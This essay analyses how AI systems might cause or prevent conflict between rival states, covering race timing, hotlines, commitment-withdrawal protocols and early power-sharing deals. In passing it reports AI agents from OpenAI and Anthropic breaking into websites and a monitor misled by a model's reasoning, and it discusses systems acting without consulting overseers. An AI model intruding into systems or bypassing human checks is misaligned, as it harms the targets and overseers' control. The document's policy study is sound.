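The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the case for reaching AGI quickly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, because much of the progress is hidden in private code and data. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the period, and AGI could also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon.

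Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own simulation systems but sharing testing methods and assumptions. A shared forecast could prevent a fight even if it were wrong. In the original dispute over a prize worth 100, where fighting cost each side 10, A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.65 and couldn't make a deal. Suppose they both trust a forecast that gives A a 0.65 chance and B a 0.35 chance, although the true odds are even. A will then accept as little as 55 and B as little as 25, so they can settle. B gets less than it should, but there is no mutual optimism, because the two estimates add up to 1. It would be difficult, though, to get B to believe a forecast that favours its rival. If each side trusted only its own system, and each system overestimated its owner's chances, mutual optimism would return.

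The risk from ambiguity is a state risk, meaning that it accumulates over time, so moving faster reduces it. Moving faster doesn't reduce step risk, which comes with each advance. Suppose ambiguity carries a 1% chance of mistaken conflict each year, and AGI is ten steps away, with each step adding a 2% chance of such a conflict. The total risk is about 33% if the steps take twenty years and 26% if they take ten. But if haste raises the risk of each step from 2% to 3%, the ten-year total is also about 33%.

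In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives a reason to expect haste to have this effect. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as governments adopt AI for national security. He also predicts that AGI for computer-based work will arrive by the end of 2027 unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, whereas Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If only two years of ambiguity remain, halving that period lowers the total risk in the example by less than one percentage point.

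Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to observe some of their rivals' progress, such as test results and the scale of their computing. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use to check rivals' claims. But she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A fast and secretive race would leave governments less time to learn about one another, and the systems they were assessing would change more quickly.

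### Slowing down, and what to do with the time

In late November 2026, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. For now, delays by individual companies, like Anthropic's in November, are more likely than a national pause.

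A delay helps mostly with flaws that developers were already correcting quickly. In the last section's example, errors from the flaw that was easy to test for halved every three months. Errors from the flaw that was hard to test for, which caused most of the expected conflicts, halved every four years. A 90-day wait, at the upper end of what Amodei proposes, would halve the errors from the easy-to-test flaw but reduce those from the other by only about 4%.

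Developers would therefore have to use the time to speed up the slow correction. They could place a system in realistic disputes where the testers know the true odds, and check whether it misjudges them. This testing could take up the whole wait if each attempted correction needed a simulated crisis lasting several days.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests tournaments between the systems of different developers, so that each learns to bargain with systems unlike itself. It also considers requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones in an isolated environment. This requirement might worsen the race between developers, because later systems would have to be compatible with the first one deployed.

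Waiting also carries risk, since existing systems continue to have disputes. If the chance of mistaken conflict is 1% a year, a 90-day wait adds about a quarter of a percentage point. The wait still reduces the total risk if it lowers the risk of the next step from 2% to less than about 1.75%. But a delay by one developer does not correct its rivals' systems.

### Restraint and resilience

Governments could also slow one another down with threats. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state would not try to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its projects.

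Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks threats to attack a rival's AI projects would encourage misperception, because there is no obvious point at which a rival's progress becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and intelligence about that progress is unlikely to be reliable. Each side would examine the other's work with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Mazarr also doubts the threats are credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

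He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself hard to cripple by dispersing and hardening its AI infrastructure, keeping backups, and preserving its ability to retaliate.

Resilience can prevent an attack even if the potential attacker has misjudged the situation. In the earlier example of preventive attack, attacking was worth 30 to A, so A would attack if it thought B had more than a 50% chance of leaping ahead. Suppose B hardens its systems until A's chance of success falls from 50% to 35%. Attacking is then worth 15, and A attacks only if it puts the chance of a leap above 87.5%. In the example, A wrongly put it at 75%, so A would no longer attack even if it still made that mistake.

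This works only if A knows how resilient B is. Some measures that Mazarr recommends, such as hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, would make B's strength harder to judge, and Kreps wants to reduce that ambiguity. B would have to keep the locations of its systems secret and still show that they could survive an attack.

Mazarr's plan also depends on superintelligence emerging, as he expects, through many small and uneven advances, so that no single moment offers one country complete dominance. He admits that a sudden threshold could change this, and that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

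### Could the agents be cautious?

An agent that knows it makes mistakes might be careful about starting a fight. Whether this helps depends on what it knows about its mistakes.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.65, then learns that its estimates are often wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction. It now thinks its true chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, fighting is worth 70 in the first case and 40 in the second. The average is 55, the same as A expected before, so A demands just as much even though it is less certain.

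A now has a reason to gather evidence. Suppose B offers an even split, and A can find out which estimate is right before it answers. A will fight if its chance of winning is 0.8 and accept 50 if its chance is 0.5. Its average payoff is then 60, which is 5 more than it would expect without the evidence. If the true odds are even, A will discover this and the two will settle.

Waiting is no longer worthwhile if a rival gains enough strength in the meantime. If B used the delay to reduce A's chance of winning by five percentage points, and lowered its offer from 50 to 45 to match, A's average would fall back to 55, erasing the benefit of waiting. An agent in a close race may therefore be right, by its own standards, to act on an estimate it knows to be poor. It could still hedge, for example by making a commitment that expires or by demanding slightly less.

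An agent can correct its estimate of its chance of winning without new evidence only if it knows whether it tends to guess too high or too low. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, most models were overconfident, so lowering their estimates would usually have helped. But Gemini 2.0 Flash underrated itself, and the same correction would have made it less accurate. If an agent correctly puts its chance at 0.5 but subtracts 0.1 as a precaution, it will accept a settlement worth as little as 30, even though fighting is worth 40 to it. A rival that knows this can take advantage by offering only 30.

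The most cautious system would accept any deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers would probably reject this approach because anyone could exploit such a system. But if a system will refuse some offers, bargaining can fail.

An agent must also act on its doubts, which Claude failed to do in one of Payne's simulated crises.

### Asking a person first

An AI system that tries to do what its overseers want should check with them before it does anything irreversible. Two such systems could start a war that none of their overseers wanted only if at least one system misjudged the dispute or misunderstood its overseers' wishes, and consultation failed to correct the mistake.

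Consultation can fail because there is no time, or because a rival would gain an advantage while the system waited. The system may not realise that a decision is serious enough to ask about, or it may already have made a commitment that its overseers can't undo. If the overseers know only what the system tells them, they could also share its misperception, as Anthropic's monitor did after reading Mythos 5's reasoning.

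These failures are likely to come when the system most needs help. Suppose a system misjudges 5% of its confrontations, and its overseers catch 90% of the mistakes it brings to them. In one confrontation in five, it has no time to ask. If mistakes are equally common in rushed and unhurried confrontations, consultation prevents 72% of them. But if the system misjudges 15% of the rushed confrontations and 2.5% of the others, which is still 5% overall, consultation prevents only 36%.

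Competition makes the rushed cases more common. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* sets out the argument that a race to AGI would increase the advantage of systems that don't wait for people.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed this problem in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In China's account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

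VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The agreement also doesn't define what counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves a recommendation every few seconds is involved but can do little to correct the machine's mistakes.

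### A line between Washington and Beijing

If an AI system starts a conflict by mistake, its government could try to explain this before the other side retaliates. In September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one says "AI".

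The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that a hotline could help in cases like that of OpenAI, whose agents had broken into websites including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports his warning that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

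A hotline doesn't solve that problem unless the caller can offer evidence. Suppose B finds A's software in its power grid and thinks there is a 20% chance that A put it there on purpose. A calls to say it was an accident. A government that had planned the attack would say the same, so the call alone gives B no reason to change its estimate. Fearon makes this point about announcements that a bluffing state could make just as easily. Now suppose A can also send records of what its agents did. If A could produce convincing records after 80% of real accidents but could fake them after only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving such records should lower B's estimate from 20% to about 3%. The hotline would be much more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand which records they would exchange.

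They still had much to settle in November. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, said in comments carried by The Straits Times that much depended on how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent listed setting up the channel as an aim of the Shenzhen talks, so it did not yet exist two months after the announcement. Trump and Xi then met for an hour amid a dispute over American restrictions on AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says they were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

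### Time to withdraw a commitment

Agents racing to commit bind themselves before they know whether their rivals have done the same. The "boomerang" protocol would let them withdraw a commitment. Every commitment must go through a system that all the agents trust, such as an international body or a shared electronic ledger, and becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that committed second may make its decision depend on the other's.

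In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose A commits at noon to standing firm, and B does the same a minute later, before it has heard about A's commitment. Without a delay, each loses 100. Under the protocol, B can submit a decision to withdraw if A stands firm. A then stands firm and gains 10, while B withdraws and loses 5.

The decisions are sealed because the agents would otherwise race to announce them. Anyone who learns of a decision early can cancel the commitment, so revealing it to a rival would be foolish. An optional rule lets the first agent make its decision depend on a later offer, in case the second thinks of a deal that suits both better. The delay also gives the agents time to notice conflicts that aren't obvious, such as the one between the two standards of fairness.

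The protocol fails if agents can bind themselves outside it. An AI system that can alter its own code can commit without a ledger, so commitments made through the protocol would have to be easier to make or more credible than those made outside it. An agent might also evade the secrecy rule by giving its decision to a trusted intermediary. And B can still stand firm unconditionally, hoping that A will back down. If A and B are both overconfident that the other will back down, the protocol only delays their crash by an hour or a day.

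### Making conflict less destructive

Another proposal aims to limit the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% of the influence and the other demands 80%. By default, the second would respond by setting off a doomsday device. If both agree to renegotiate after a clash, they still make the same demands but fall back on an ordinary struggle for control instead.

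The AI systems' demands must stay the same. Suppose two systems, A and B, play Chicken and find a way to reduce each one's loss in a clash from 100 to 10.

| Cost of a clash to each | How often each stands firm | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.5 |
| 10, with no change in behaviour | 9.5% | +0.3 |
| 10, after both adjust to the lower cost | 67% | −3.3 |

Both agents gain if they behave as they did before. But if they stand firm more often because a clash is now less harmful, they clash in 44% of disputes and both end up worse off than when a clash was ruinous. An agent should therefore agree to the change only if it won't encourage its rival to demand more. The agenda leaves open how to guarantee this.

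Agents can benefit from a safe Pareto improvement even if they disagree about what is fair or misjudge their chances. In the exposure model, it would reduce the share of mistaken conflicts that do permanent damage, though it doesn't correct any misperception.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that someone might rule them out by accident. One such method is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, something it would not otherwise care about, so that rivals threaten this instead of anything that matters. A developer might sensibly forbid its system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when there is nobody to ask. The Center's researchers have found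 most current models poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, so these models are little help with such questions.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may find it easier to share power while each still has a good chance of losing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. Splitting the resources evenly would give each 5,000.

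An agreement like this could survive a lot of overconfidence. A side that puts its chance of winning at p values the gamble at 10,000^p units. If both sides put their chances at 65%, each values the gamble at about 400 units, and even at 90% each values it at about 4,000. Both would still prefer the even split, because each cares much more about avoiding ruin than about winning everything. The mutual optimism that led A and B to fight over a prize worth 100 would not prevent agreement here.

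Whether the parties would accept an even split depends on how they value resources. An agent that values 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000 would refuse to split 10,000 evenly if it thought it had more than a 50% chance of winning them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human negotiators are more likely than AI systems to put avoiding catastrophe ahead of relative gains. People today also know less about which agreement would favour them, so they have less to argue over. Both points suggest that developers or governments should negotiate before they delegate negotiation to their AI systems.

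The opportunity shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. In the example, once one side has more than about a 92% chance of winning, it will no longer accept an even split.

The case against early agreements is that the parties would be making permanent decisions while their judgement is still poor. A party might give up a share of future resources and only later understand what it was worth. An agreement is also hard to enforce once one side is strong enough to break it. Forethought considers handing enforcement to AI systems that would retaliate automatically, or to a jointly built, AI-controlled military force. But automatic retaliation is itself an early commitment that could cause a war by mistake, especially if a system misreads an innocent action as a breach.

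Forethought suggests adding safeguards to a deal, such as an expiry date, a limit on how much anyone can promise, and a clause that cancels the deal if an agreed future AI model judges that it was unwise when it was made. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would be. But with an expiry date, both sides may race to be stronger when renegotiation begins. Forethought is unsure whether the great powers could enforce such a deal but is more hopeful than not.

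### Do small failures teach in time?

Developers and governments may not need to foresee every danger if minor failures warn them first. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a scenario in which two developers release early systems that deal badly with each other. Neither developer knows why, but both keep adjusting their systems until the trouble stops, and the more powerful systems that follow inherit the improvement. This requires repeated failures, good feedback and enough time between generations of systems.

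If there are ten minor failures for every catastrophic one, and they arrive at random, the chance that a minor one comes first is about 91%. If people need three warnings before they act, the chance that all three come before a catastrophe is 75%. Both figures assume that somebody notices the warnings, but some victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's models had not noticed them.

The failures of 2026 led to some changes. Anthropic built tests for biased reasoning, and OpenAI's incidents gave advocates of a US–China hotline a concrete example. But four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the two governments had still not set up their channel. Nobody has authority over both governments the way regulators had authority over the exchanges after the 2010 market crash.

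People also learned only about the kind of failure they had seen. They learned little from the break-ins about how AI systems judge a rival's strength or willingness to fight.

Liao told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that people should work these out before "paying a terrible price". Militaries could do this now in exercises with the AI systems they already have.
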